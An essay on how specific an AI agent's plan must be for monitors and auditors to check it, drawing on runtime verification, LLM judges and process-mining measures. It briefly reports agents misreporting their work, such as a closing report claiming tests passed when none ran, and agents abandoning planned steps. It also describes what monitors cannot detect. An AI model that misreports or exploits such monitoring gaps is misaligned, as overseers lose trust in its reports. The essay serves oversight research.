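# How specific an agent's upfront plan must be to work as a checkable commitment

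## What makes a plan a checkable commitment?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most agents now combine a large language model, a program that produces text, with tools such as a command line, a file editor or a company's refund system. People use agents to repair software and handle customer requests, often with nobody watching each step. Many agents write a plan before they begin. If someone then compares the agent's actions with the plan, the plan can work as a commitment, which the agent either keeps or breaks. Whether the plan works as a commitment depends a good deal on how specific it is.

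### The agent loop and the trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final message. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

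Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in how a program parses dates. It might run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant file, open it, edit it and run the tests again. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, gives almost this sequence for a request to fix failing tests. The agent uses each result to choose the next step, and at the start neither it nor the user knows what the error message will be.

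A trace is the recorded sequence of actions and observations in one run. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's machine. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a leaner trace centred on tool calls, because the model's reasoning has outside effects only through them. Traces can be long, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reports a median of 59 actions per session across 5,851 sessions from real software developers.

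They also distinguish three records of a session: the plan, the log of executed tool calls, and the agent's closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the harness writes the log, so the log is the record to check a plan against. The closing report is a poor substitute. On average it mentioned about one action in eleven, and in one session the agent reported that all tests passed when the log contained no test runs, only text searches through the test files.

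### Why a stated plan does not bind by itself

An agent's plan is more text in its prompt. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents instructed to repair bugs in four phases: locate the bug, reproduce the failure with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They describe such a plan as "only advisory and without enforcement". The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and the plan becomes a smaller part of that context as error messages and file contents accumulate. When the context fills up, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and the summary may omit detailed early instructions.

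Plans that the agent writes for itself are no more binding. Codex offers its model a tool for updating the plan, listed next to the command line and web search. AGCodex, a package of agent software written in Rust, has a tool of the same name. Its function, in AGCodex's *plan_tool.rs*, sends the list of steps to the user's display and returns "Plan updated" to the model. In a comment that begins "This function doesn't do anything useful", the programmer explains that the value lies in a structured record that other programs can read and show. The function never compares the next tool call with the plan. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions abandoned, on average, 27.7% of the steps they had stated.

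Enforcement has to come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) advises developers not to rely on a written instruction for anything that must never happen. The model usually follows the instruction, but it can fail to when the session is long, the situation is ambiguous, or an attacker has planted instructions in a file it reads. The recommended alternative is a hook, which is code that the harness runs at fixed moments. A hook can inspect a tool call and block it before it executes.

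This kind of hook is a simple monitor. A monitor is any program, model or person that reads a trace and reports whether the agent has met a requirement. Many requirements depend on earlier events, so checking them requires memory. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), the monitor blocks a refund because the agent has not yet verified that the customer's return arrived. Xiao and colleagues turn each requirement into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads actions. The same automaton can block a forbidden action during the run or grade a recorded trace afterwards.

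### Plans and policies

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a plan, which describes how the agent may complete a task, from a policy, which specifies what the agent may do along the way. In the paper's notation, a step is a triple e = (a, I, O), where a is the action, I its inputs and O its outputs. A plan is a sequence of steps (e₁, …, e_T) or, more generally, a directed graph whose arrows connect steps that depend on one another. A policy is a test π applied to a proposed step and the history before it, and π(e) = 1 means that the step may go ahead. The test can also be applied to whole plans, and those that pass form a subset P_π of all possible plans P.

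Their example is the task of summarizing the latest email from Alice and drafting a reply. One version of the plan is a plain-English checklist: search for the most recent email from Alice, summarize the key points, and draft a polite reply. The other is a sequence of typed steps. The first retrieves exactly one email with Alice as sender and stores it as "emails", the second takes "emails" and produces "summary", and the third takes "summary" and produces "draft".

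Both versions describe the same work, but the typed one fixes the number of emails, the sender and the path the data takes. A program could detect if the agent opened a second message or wrote the reply from something other than the summary. With the checklist, a person would have to decide whether glancing at an older email for background counts as a departure, and what "polite" means. A policy for this task might forbid sending anything, and many different plans would satisfy it.

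In the architecture that Xiang and colleagues propose, one component writes the plan and the policy, a second approves them, a third turns the plan into concrete actions, and a fourth allows or blocks each action by checking it against the policy. The plan in this design only guides the agent, but it becomes a commitment if its clauses (the separately checkable statements within it) also divide behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, as the policy does. A clause can also require the agent to do something, such as run a test, whereas a policy of this kind only allows or blocks the steps the agent proposes.

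### Specificity

Writers on agents use "plan" to mean very different things. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of concrete tool actions, which someone can test against a safety requirement before, during or after execution. In the Agent Client Protocol's *Agent Plan*, a specification for how agents report to the programs through which people use them, a plan can be a list of steps or just a formatted document.

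We can compare such different things by the behaviour each one leaves open. Let T be the set of all traces the agent could produce on the task, and let L(p) be the traces in T that plan p permits. The smaller L(p) is, the more specific the plan. Logicians treat requirements the same way. In Xiao and colleagues' system, for example, a formula stands for the set of traces that satisfy it.

Suppose an agent always performs exactly five actions, each chosen from the same ten. It has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible traces. If one of the ten actions is a network call, a clause forbidding it leaves 9⁵ = 59,049 traces. Also requiring the fifth action to be a full test run leaves 9⁴ = 6,561. A plan that names all five actions in order leaves one.

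A plan's length has little to do with whether it works as a checkable commitment. The instruction "use no network" rules out many possible traces, while ten pages of "carefully" and "where appropriate" may rule out none.

### Three plans for one bug

Here are three plans that an agent might offer for the date-parsing bug. The vague plan is to fix the bug with care. The detailed plan names every file, line and command in order, from the first file the agent will open to the last command it will run. The middle plan has five clauses:

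- edit only the date module;
- write a failing test before any edit;
- run the full test suite before finishing;
- use no network;
- ask before changing a public function, meaning one that code elsewhere may call.

To hold an agent to its plan, an overseer needs a clause the agent could fail to meet, observable evidence of whether the agent met it, and someone to check that evidence.

A clause is checkable only if some possible trace would break it. An edit to the billing code would break the first clause of the middle plan, but no particular action would prove that the agent worked without care. Even the middle plan is ambiguous, because a new test usually goes in a file outside the date module, and the first clause, read literally, forbids adding the test that the second requires. The two clauses are consistent if "edit" means a change to the application's code and test files are exempt.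 Liu and colleagues made much the same distinction when they sorted recorded actions into phases. They counted a new test written before any change to application code as reproduction, and the change itself as patching. Two people and an automatic labeller then classified 320 sampled actions with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. Terms like these can therefore be precise enough to check, provided someone has defined them.

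When a reasonable-looking clause can't be checked, the problem is usually missing evidence. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, allow three outcomes when an auditor compares a rule with a record: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. They prove that if a rule depends on some piece of information and none of the relevant entries contains it, the outcome is undecidable however many events the log holds. An auditor therefore cannot use a log without approvals to tell whether an agent asked before changing a public function. The gap is less obvious for the network clause, because the log may contain only a command to run the tests, while the tests themselves contact a server. To make that clause checkable, someone has to record the traffic or cut the connection.

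The test-suite clause is easier to check because the command and its output normally appear in the log. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, Codex cites terminal logs and test outputs so that a user can trace each step. The record also has to be trustworthy. Nian and colleagues grade how well a record is protected, from no protection to digitally signed entries, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that produced them.

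Someone then has to check the log, because the middle plan is about as binding as the vague one if nobody opens the log file. Different clauses can have different checkers. A short program can compare the path of each edited file with the path of the date module. A program can also easily tell whether a function is public in a language that marks public functions, but where public functions are indicated only by convention, the check may take a knowledgeable reader.

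### What an overseer gains and loses

Each clause added to a plan gives the overseer another way to catch a bad run, but it also adds a check that a good run could fail. How much that matters depends on what the overseer wants the plan for.

One use of a plan is to let someone review it before the agent acts. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes a plan without editing the source files. A plan to "fix the bug with care" gives a reviewer nothing to object to. The middle plan takes half a minute to read, and a developer who knows the program might object that the fault is probably in the time-zone code, outside the date module. The detailed plan contains far more to object to, but the reviewer would have to do much of the debugging to judge whether the agent has picked the right line.

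Overseers also want to notice when an agent goes off course, either because it has misread the task or because text planted on a web page has redirected it. An edit to the login code violates the middle plan immediately, so a monitor can stop it. The same edit doesn't violate the vague plan, so the monitor wouldn't flag it. Under the detailed plan, the monitor would flag almost any surprise, such as an error message that points to a different line or a command that needs an extra option. The agent must then either break the plan or carry out steps that no longer make sense. Xiang and colleagues point out that in debugging, nobody can know in advance which files the agent will need to read or change, which is part of their case for letting agents revise their plans.

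The last use of a plan is in an audit after something has gone wrong. Nian and colleagues describe a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. A day later the recipient complains that it gave away confidential details. An auditor now has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with the rules and who was responsible, and can check compliance against a plan on file. Suppose that the date-parsing fix also causes trouble, and a month later another team's software fails because a public function returns dates in a new format. With the middle plan, the auditor looks in the trace for the agent's request for permission. With the vague plan, the two teams can argue indefinitely about whether the agent took care. With the detailed plan, the auditor may find forty departures, nearly all of them harmless, and has to work out which one broke the other team's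 software.

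## When is a plan too vague for any action to break it?

A plan to fix the date-parsing bug "carefully" and a plan to fix it "eventually" are both hard to break, but for different reasons. Runtime verification, the study of how to check a running system against a specification, helps distinguish those reasons.

### Good prefixes, bad prefixes and three verdicts

A monitor has to judge a run from a prefix of its trace, meaning the part that has happened so far. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give the monitor three possible verdicts. It reports "false" if no continuation of the prefix could satisfy the clause, "true" if every continuation would, and "?" otherwise. A prefix that gets "false" is called bad, and one that gets "true" is called good. If L(p) is the set of traces that plan p permits, a prefix is bad when no trace in L(p) begins with it.

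After ten local actions, the verdict on the clause "use no network" is still "?". It becomes "false" at the first network request. It never becomes "true" while the agent is running, because the next action could be a network request.

Bollig proves that the verdicts "true" and "false" are permanent, so an agent that edits the billing code and then restores it has still broken the clause "edit only the date module". An overseer who cares only about the finished code should instead write "the final version differs from the original only in the date module". The agent can still satisfy this clause after undoing other edits, but nobody can check it until the end.

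### Safety, co-safety and liveness

"Use no network" is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, one that no continuation can make compliant. "Eventually a test passes" is a co-safety property because every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, here the steps through the first passing test. It is also a liveness property, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) define in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* as one that no finite prefix can refute. No number of failed tests can break this plan, because the next one might pass.

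These definitions assume endless runs because the theory mainly concerns systems that keep responding to their surroundings indefinitely. Most agent runs stop, but an overseer watching one partway through is in much the same position as if it were endless, since they don't know how many actions remain.

### Why monitorability is not enough

Bollig calls a clause monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict of "true" or "false". "Eventually a test passes" qualifies, because a passing test would always make the verdict "true". But however long the agent goes without a passing test, the monitor can only report "?", never "false", so the clause barely constrains the agent.

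*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) found no generally accepted definition of "monitorable" and ordered the existing ones by how much each guarantees about the monitor. The weakest guarantees only that the monitor never gives a wrong verdict, and a monitor can achieve this for any property by never giving a verdict.

A commitment's monitor must be able to report "false". Amjad and colleagues call a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or if every trace satisfies it. We leave out the second case and call a plan breakable if it has at least one bad prefix, meaning a prefix that cannot be extended into any trace the plan permits. Otherwise, the plan is unbreakable.

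A clause that some action can break need not be a safety property, meaning one whose every violation is certain after finitely many steps. Suppose an agent promises to write a failing test and to edit nothing until it has done so. Editing first breaks the promise at once. An agent that reads files forever also breaks it, because it never writes the test, but at every step it could still go on to keep the promise.

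*Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) shows how to isolate the part of a property that a monitor can refute. It defines a property's safety completion as the smallest safety property that contains it, and proves that the two have exactly the same bad prefixes. The completion of the promise above is "no edit before a failing test", which doesn't require that a failing test ever exist. The completion of "eventually a test passes" permits every trace, so no action can break that promise.

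An agent can keep a plan made only of prohibitions by doing nothing. To hold the agent to doing some work, the overseer needs a clause that requires an action by a certain point.

### Deadlines and endings

The plan "A test passes within the first fifty actions" can be broken, because fifty actions with no passing test form a bad prefix. In Bollig's classification, the formula Xp, which means that p holds at the next step, is both a safety and a co-safety property. A fixed deadline is also both, but spans more steps, and the monitor always reaches a verdict by the time the deadline expires.

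The end of the run can also serve as a deadline. Aceto and colleagues note that if all traces are finite and the monitor can detect where they end, every property is monitorable. A Codex run ends with the model's final message, so the harness can check whether a test passed "before finishing". But the harness may not be able to decide this until the work is over, which is too late to block anything, and an agent that never finishes never breaks the clause. A limit on the number of actions fixes the second problem. The plan should also specify whether the run counts as finished if it crashes or the user interrupts it.

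A monitor can never confirm or rule out some properties of an endless run. Amjad and colleagues give the example that every request is eventually acknowledged. Suppose a customer-service agent that runs indefinitely commits to answering every customer eventually. Whatever its record shows so far, it could still keep the commitment by answering everyone from then on, or break it by never answering again while customers keep writing. The monitor's verdict is therefore always "?", meaning undecided. If the commitment is instead to answer every customer within an hour, a log that records times can show that the agent broke it.

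The table shows what a finite record can establish about each kind of clause while the run could still continue.

| Clause | Can a record confirm it? | Can a record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the network | No | Yes |
| Eventually pass a test | Yes | No |
| Write a failing test, and edit nothing until then | Yes | Yes, if the agent edits first |
| Pass a test within fifty actions | Yes | Yes |
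| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The philosopher Karl Popper described a similar asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A single white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ones can prove it. One sighting confirms "there is a white raven", but no search can refute it because it gives no place or time. Popper held that a statement has more content the more it forbids, and he measured that content by the observations that would contradict it. In the earlier example, 40,951 of the agent's 100,000 possible traces would contradict the clause forbidding the network.

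Popper also argued that a statement with more content is less likely to be true. Similarly, a plan that forbids more is easier to break. But an agent can often make its plan true by following it, which a scientist cannot do with a theory. So when an agent breaks its plan, the overseer still has to find out whether the plan was bad or the agent strayed.

### Four ways a clause can escape refutation

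Some clauses in a plan hold no matter what the agent does. "The agent may run the tests before finishing" is true whether or not the agent runs them, and so is "the agent will run the tests or proceed without them". A quick way to recognize such a clause is that a monitor can mark it true before the agent has done anything.

Other clauses have no deadline. "Clean up temporary files" and "keep the user informed" both sound firm, but an agent that has done neither can always say it was going to do so later.

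A clause can also concern something the observer cannot see. In an example from Bollig, a system shows the signal p, and in some runs a hidden error occurs. In one version, the system keeps showing p at every step after the error, so runs with and without the error look the same and no observer can detect it. In another version, the signal changes to r two steps after the error, so anyone who sees r knows the error occurred.

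Carelessness can be like the error that leaves no sign. Suppose one agent reads the date module closely and edits the right line, while another opens the same files, guesses, and makes the same edit. Their logs are identical, so a clause such as "understand the code before editing it" has no bad prefix that the overseer could recognize. Clauses about intentions, such as "act in the user's interest", have the same problem. To check such clauses, the overseer needs a visible event that reliably follows a violation, as r follows the error. A test suite provides this only in part, because some careless edits pass every test. Bollig also describes a system in which r always follows the error but can take arbitrarily long to appear. This is closer to the case where another team's software fails a month after the fix.

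A faulty record can hide even an event that is normally visible. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) covers channels that lose, repeat, reorder or corrupt events. A log that loses an entry can omit a network request, and one that swaps two neighbouring entries can make a test written just after an edit appear to come first. The clause about writing a test before any edit therefore depends on the log keeping events in order, while the network clause does not.

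Finally, an agent can avoid breaking its plan if the plan uses words that can be read in several ways. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. "With care" is both ambiguous and vague. It could mean changing as little as possible or checking as much as possible, and even if everyone agrees that it means checking, no particular number of tests separates careful work from careless work.

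When a plan is ambiguous, the overseer may see everything the agent did and still be unable to say whether it broke the plan. The agent has clearly broken the plan only if no reasonable reading permits what it did. If the plan promises a careful code change, for example, a one-line patch with no tests complies if "careful" means changing little, and a large rewrite with forty new tests complies if it means checking a lot, so neither clearly breaks the plan.

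### Making the vague plan breakable

The middle plan from the earlier example can be read as a more specific version of "fix the bug with care", and each of its clauses rules out something the agent could otherwise do.

The plan can replace "the bug" with "write a failing test before any edit". The test specifies which behaviour is wrong, and an edit with no failing test on record breaks the clause. But the test may cover only part of the problem, such as one date format when the user complained about three. The clause also forbids a quick trial edit to learn about a fault that is hard to reproduce.

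Replacing "fix" with "run the full test suite before finishing" gives the plan a deadline. But the plan no longer commits the agent to a result, since the agent can run the tests and have them all fail. The overseer could require the tests to pass, but then an agent that couldn't fix the bug would have to break the plan, keep working indefinitely or tamper with the tests. If the plan only requires running the tests, the agent can stop and report that it failed.

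"With care" becomes three restrictions, each of which the agent would break by a particular action:

- "Edit only the date module" stands in for keeping the change small, and rules out a good fix if the fault is in the time-zone code.
- "Use no network" keeps the agent away from outside systems, but also from the online documentation of the date library.
- "Ask before changing a public function" protects other teams' code at the cost of waiting for an answer, and does nothing to protect the functions that only this program uses.

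The five clauses still leave out some of what people mean by care. An agent could satisfy all of them by adding a line to the date module that returns the right answer for the one date in its test. So the translation permits some careless runs as well as forbidding some careful ones. The overseer can leave "with care" in the plan as guidance, as long as nobody relies on it as a check.

### Could a model judge check the vague plan instead?

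An overseer might skip the translation and have a language model read the agent's trace and judge whether the agent took care. The model can choose between readings of a vague plan, but it can't supply a missing deadline or detect an event that left no sign in the trace. Its value as a judge therefore depends on whether models choose readings consistently and whether they choose as people would.

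Judges often disagree about whether a response complies with broad principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, asked three models whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, compared with 0.99 when Liu and colleagues' labellers sorted actions into well-defined phases.

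Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from oversights. In one case, o3 faulted an explanation of how banks assess loans for having no disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as an educational example. The researchers designed their scenarios to set values against each other, so everyday cases would probably divide the judges less.

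*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule "Demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", which is very close to "with care". It was one of 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's list of principles for its model. Five openly available models judged real chatbot conversations against each rule. For 20 of the rules, their judgments were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations, and the caution rule was among the five that divided them most. Disagreement generally fell when the researchers told all the models to interpret a rule in the same way, for example narrowly, but the size of the drop depended on the rule.

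These judges are now old, but newer ones still disagree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used a panel of five judges that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. On criteria for medical conversations, the panel's agreement was only 0.375 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Judges do much better with specific criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software design, models gave nine verdicts on each of 39,698 response-criterion pairs, and the verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.836 for agreement. On a smaller sample, a single model verdict matched a human reviewer 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers matched each other.

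The tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison with Zhang and colleagues' figure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers a cleaner test, because the same five LLM judges and three people scored the same answers under different criteria. When the criterion was how well the answer did the task, the correlation between the judges and the people was 88% of the correlation among the people. Under two more subjective criteria, the correlation between the judges and the people was 58% and 66% of that among the people.

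The most direct evidence on agent traces comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models judge whether a coding run met a single stated requirement. The runs averaged about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). The best judge, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4% on a measure that gives equal weight to requirements met and requirements missed, close to the human reference of 90.5%. Before the test, however, the researchers removed about 6% of the requirements as ambiguous or unverifiable, including demands for the "most up-to-date" information with no date fixed. The result is therefore encouraging for clauses like those in the middle plan, but it is weak evidence about whether a judge could check a phrase like "with care".

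When an overseer rewrites a vague clause because judges disagree about it, the judges may come to agree on a reading that isn't the one people had in mind. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria that most divided their panel of judges. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

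Dropping the disputed criteria may work better than rewriting them. When *CalibratedRubric* (2026) kept only the criteria on which judges agreed most, their agreement with human labels on one dataset rose from 0.604 to 0.743. The judges were still too lenient on that dataset, marking between 55.6% and 62.9% of criteria as met when people marked 47.1%. But model judges can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models comparing code with a written requirement often rejected correct code, and that asking them to explain and repair the faults could make the problem much worse.

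Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a model given a term with several legitimate meanings will settle on one without the discussion people would normally have. The judge of a plan may likewise fix the meaning of "with care" only after the agent has acted. The overseer can reduce the problem by naming the judge and its instructions in advance, so that a verdict of "careless" from that judge would break the clause. But the agent is then committed to the judge's interpretation of care, which the plan doesn't state. The overseer could ask the judge to write down before the run what it will count as careless, but a useful answer would be a list of clauses much like the five above.

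## How can the specificity of a plan be measured?

A plan can forbid too little or too much even if its clauses are precise and checkable. The three main ways to measure how much it forbids are to count the traces it permits, compare those traces with the acceptable ones, or have people score the written text.

### Counting permitted traces

If an agent has four kinds of action (read, test, edit and network) and every run lasts five actions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible traces. The clause "no network" leaves three choices at each step, so it permits 3⁵ = 243 of them.

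The clause "a test before any edit" permits 528 traces. These include the 2⁵ = 32 traces that contain neither a test nor an edit. Each of the other 992 traces contains at least one of the two, and by symmetry a test comes first in half of them, which adds 496.

A real agent has too many possible traces to list this way, since a run of 59 actions with four kinds of action has about 3 × 10³⁵. But a program can count them without listing them. *Counting and Sampling Traces in Regular Languages* (2025) treats counting a program's behaviours as counting the sequences that a finite automaton accepts. The automaton for "a test before any edit" needs only two states, "no test yet" and "tested", and the counting program calculates how many sequences lead to each state at each step.

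The restriction a plan p imposes can be expressed in bits as log₂(|T| / |L(p)|), where T is the set of all possible traces and L(p) is the set that p permits. Each additional bit halves the number of permitted traces.

| Plan | Traces permitted | Restriction in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No clauses | 1,024 | 0 |
| A test before any edit | 528 | 1.0 |
| No network | 243 | 2.1 |
| Both clauses | 122 | 3.1 |
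| One fixed sequence | 1 | 10 |

The two clauses together have close to the sum of their separate bits, because they restrict nearly independent things. A clause that repeats another in different words adds no bits.

A clause's bit count can depend on how long the run is. "No network" removes a quarter of the choices at every step, or about 0.4 bits per action, while "a test before any edit" stays close to one bit however long the agent works. Over 59 actions, the network clause scores about 24.5 bits and the test clause 1.0. It would be odd to conclude that the network clause is 24 times as specific, since the gap grows only because the run is longer.

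The count also depends on how finely the observer divides up the agent's actions. Four kinds of action is a very coarse division. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' tool calls, each entry in a trace holds the tool's name, arguments, result and position. If the observer splits "edit" into edits to the date module and edits elsewhere, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible traces. The clause "edit only the date module", which could not be stated with four kinds of action, permits 1,024 of them, a restriction of 1.6 bits. The restriction from "no network" drops from 2.1 bits to 1.6, although the clause forbids exactly what it did before.

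Leaving a kind of action out of the trace can matter much more than this. *Agents as Software* describes an agent that must answer each email from a certain sender. If the trace records only reading and sending emails, an agent that leaks a password between reading the email and replying appears to comply. The specification may look strict when measured against the recorded actions, but it doesn't restrict the leak.

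Even with a good choice of actions, a plain count weights all traces equally. A trace of five network calls, which no sensible agent would make, counts as much as the trace that fixes the bug. So an overseer can use the number of bits to judge how much a plan forbids, but not whether it forbids the right things.

### Fitness and precision

Process mining is a field that compares records of how an organization's work was done, such as the handling of orders, with models of how it should be done. Its researchers use a pair of measures that deal with this problem. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, give simple versions based on whole traces. If A is the set of acceptable traces, then:

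- fitness = |A ∩ L(p)| / |A|, the share of acceptable traces that the plan permits;
- precision = |A ∩ L(p)| / |L(p)|, the share of permitted traces that are acceptable.

In process mining, A is usually the set of traces in a log, and many writers call fitness "recall".

Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,024 traces are acceptable ways to fix the date-parsing bug, and 98 of those are among the 122 that satisfy both clauses. In the other two, the agent might look something up online or make a trial edit before testing. The vague plan allows all 1,024 traces, the middle plan consists of the two clauses, and the detailed plan specifies one acceptable sequence.

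| Plan | Traces permitted | Acceptable traces permitted | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1,024 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 122 | 98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Detailed | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

An overseer would choose the vague plan based on fitness alone and the detailed plan based on precision alone. The middle plan excludes 900 of the 924 bad runs, but also two good ones.

Process miners call a model that permits everything a flower model, because its diagram shows the activities arranged around a central point like petals. In *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining*, Adams and van der Aalst (2021) compared a flower model with two others on one synthetic log. At each recorded event, they compared the activities the model allowed next with those the log showed in the same situation, then averaged the results. The flower model had a fitness of 1 and a precision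 of 0.25. A restricted model, built from only the most frequent sequences, had a fitness of 0.31 and a precision of 0.95, but the precision figure excludes the 54% of events that the model could not replay. A model they considered appropriate had a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.57. They explain that its precision is low because the model doesn't restrict the order of activities that concern different kinds of object, even where the log always shows the same order.

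These measures need a set of acceptable traces, which nobody has for a new task. The usual substitute is a log of earlier runs. But as Syring and colleagues point out, a model that lists only the traces in the log has perfect fitness and precision but would reject any good run missing from the log. Process miners therefore also assess how well a model generalizes, although they disagree on how to measure this. A log of an agent's past runs may also include bad runs.

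*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) derives models from the logs of language-model agents. Standard process-mining methods produced flower models, with precision between 0.00 and 0.80 depending on the dataset. The paper's own method permits one action to follow another if it did so in the log, except for some pairs that occurred only once. The resulting models could follow nearly every step of runs that were not used to build them, and they rejected every random sequence of actions.

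Random sequences are easy to reject, however. A model that allowed half of all possible pairs of actions would accept a random run of 50 actions less than once in a trillion tries. These models also check each action only against the one before it, so they can't require a test before any edit. If one logged run goes test, read, edit and another begins with a read, the model accepts a run that begins read, edit, with no test before the edit.

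### When a plan permits infinitely many traces

Agents often work in loops, editing and testing until the tests pass. A plan that sets no limit on the number of rounds permits infinitely many traces. *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (2017) notes that the earliest precision measure, which divides the number of observed traces by the number of permitted ones, gives zero for any model with a loop. The measure would therefore give a careful plan with one loop the same score as a plan that permits everything.

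*Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues, 2018) replaces the count with entropy, which measures how fast the number of traces grows as they get longer. The number of traces without network calls triples with each extra action, while the number of all traces quadruples, so the two sets can be compared even though both are infinite. The paper also proves that its measures are monotone, so loosening a plan to permit more traces must lower its precision if none of the new traces is acceptable. Earlier measures did not guarantee this.

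Growth rates make differences look smaller than counts do. The 100 acceptable traces of five actions amount to about 2.5 choices per action, since 2.5⁵ is roughly 100, while the vague plan allows four. The ratio of 2.5 to 4 is 0.63, which is fairly high even though nine in ten of the traces the plan allows are unacceptable. Entropy-based scores are therefore better for ranking plans than for judging how good a single plan is.

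The measures so far compare a plan with a set of good traces. To compare two plans with each other, logicians traditionally use implication. One plan implies another, and is at least as specific, if the second permits every trace that the first permits. The plan with both clauses, "no network" and "a test before any edit", implies the plan with only "no network". But implication can't rank the two clauses against each other, because each permits traces that the other forbids.

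In *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018) set out to rank pairs of formal specifications where neither implies the other. The specifications are for systems that run indefinitely, such as a lift controller. One example is a system with three switches, a, b and c. "a and b are always on" allows two of the eight possible settings at each step, while "c is always on" allows four. Neither requirement implies the other, but the second is clearly weaker.

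Their measure builds on the Hausdorff dimension, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of fractals. For a safety property, one whose every violation shows up in a finite stretch of the run, it equals the entropy:

H(L) = lim sup (1/n) log_r |Aₙ(L)|

Here r is the number of possible actions at each step, and |Aₙ(L)| is the number of different openings of length n among the permitted traces. A plan that permits everything has dimension 1, and one that permits only a single sequence has dimension 0. For the agent with four kinds of action, the plan "no network" has dimension log₄ 3, or about 0.79.

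The dimension and the entropy can differ when a requirement has no deadline. The clause "eventually stop using the network for good" is compatible with any opening, so its entropy is 1, the same as for no restriction. Its Hausdorff dimension is again 0.79, because the dimension depends only on what the agent may do once it has settled down. But a requirement to run tests infinitely often has dimension 1, so Cavezza and colleagues add a second number, which measures the behaviour that such a requirement excludes. In the lift example, this let them rank "button 1 is pressed infinitely often" as stricter than "button 2 or button 3 is pressed infinitely often".

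In their data on two sets of specifications for a hardware communication protocol, implication ranked 64% and 69% of the pairs, more than one might expect, and the new measure separated 89% and 79%. But an algorithm produced these specifications by repeatedly adding requirements to earlier ones, so each specification automatically implies those it grew from. Plans that different agents write independently would probably imply one another less often, so implication would leave more pairs unranked.

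Dimension can fail to distinguish a useful clause in an agent's plan from no clause at all. In a long run, "a test before any edit" excludes about half of all traces, but the number of possible traces quadruples at every step, and halving it doesn't change how fast it grows. The clause therefore has dimension 1, the same as no requirement. Cavezza and colleagues prove that their measure distinguishes stricter from weaker rules under certain conditions, but they warn that requirements of the form "not this until that" may not meet those conditions. Many of the most useful clauses in a plan have this form, including "ask before changing a public function". For runs of limited length, an overseer would do better to count the traces each clause allows.

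### Having people score written plans

Counting requires a formal version of the plan, but most plans are written in prose. The best evidence on scoring prose plans comes from science, where researchers increasingly preregister their studies. Before they see any data, they file a plan that states their hypotheses and how they will analyse the results. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Readers can later compare what the researchers did with the plan, as they can with an agent.

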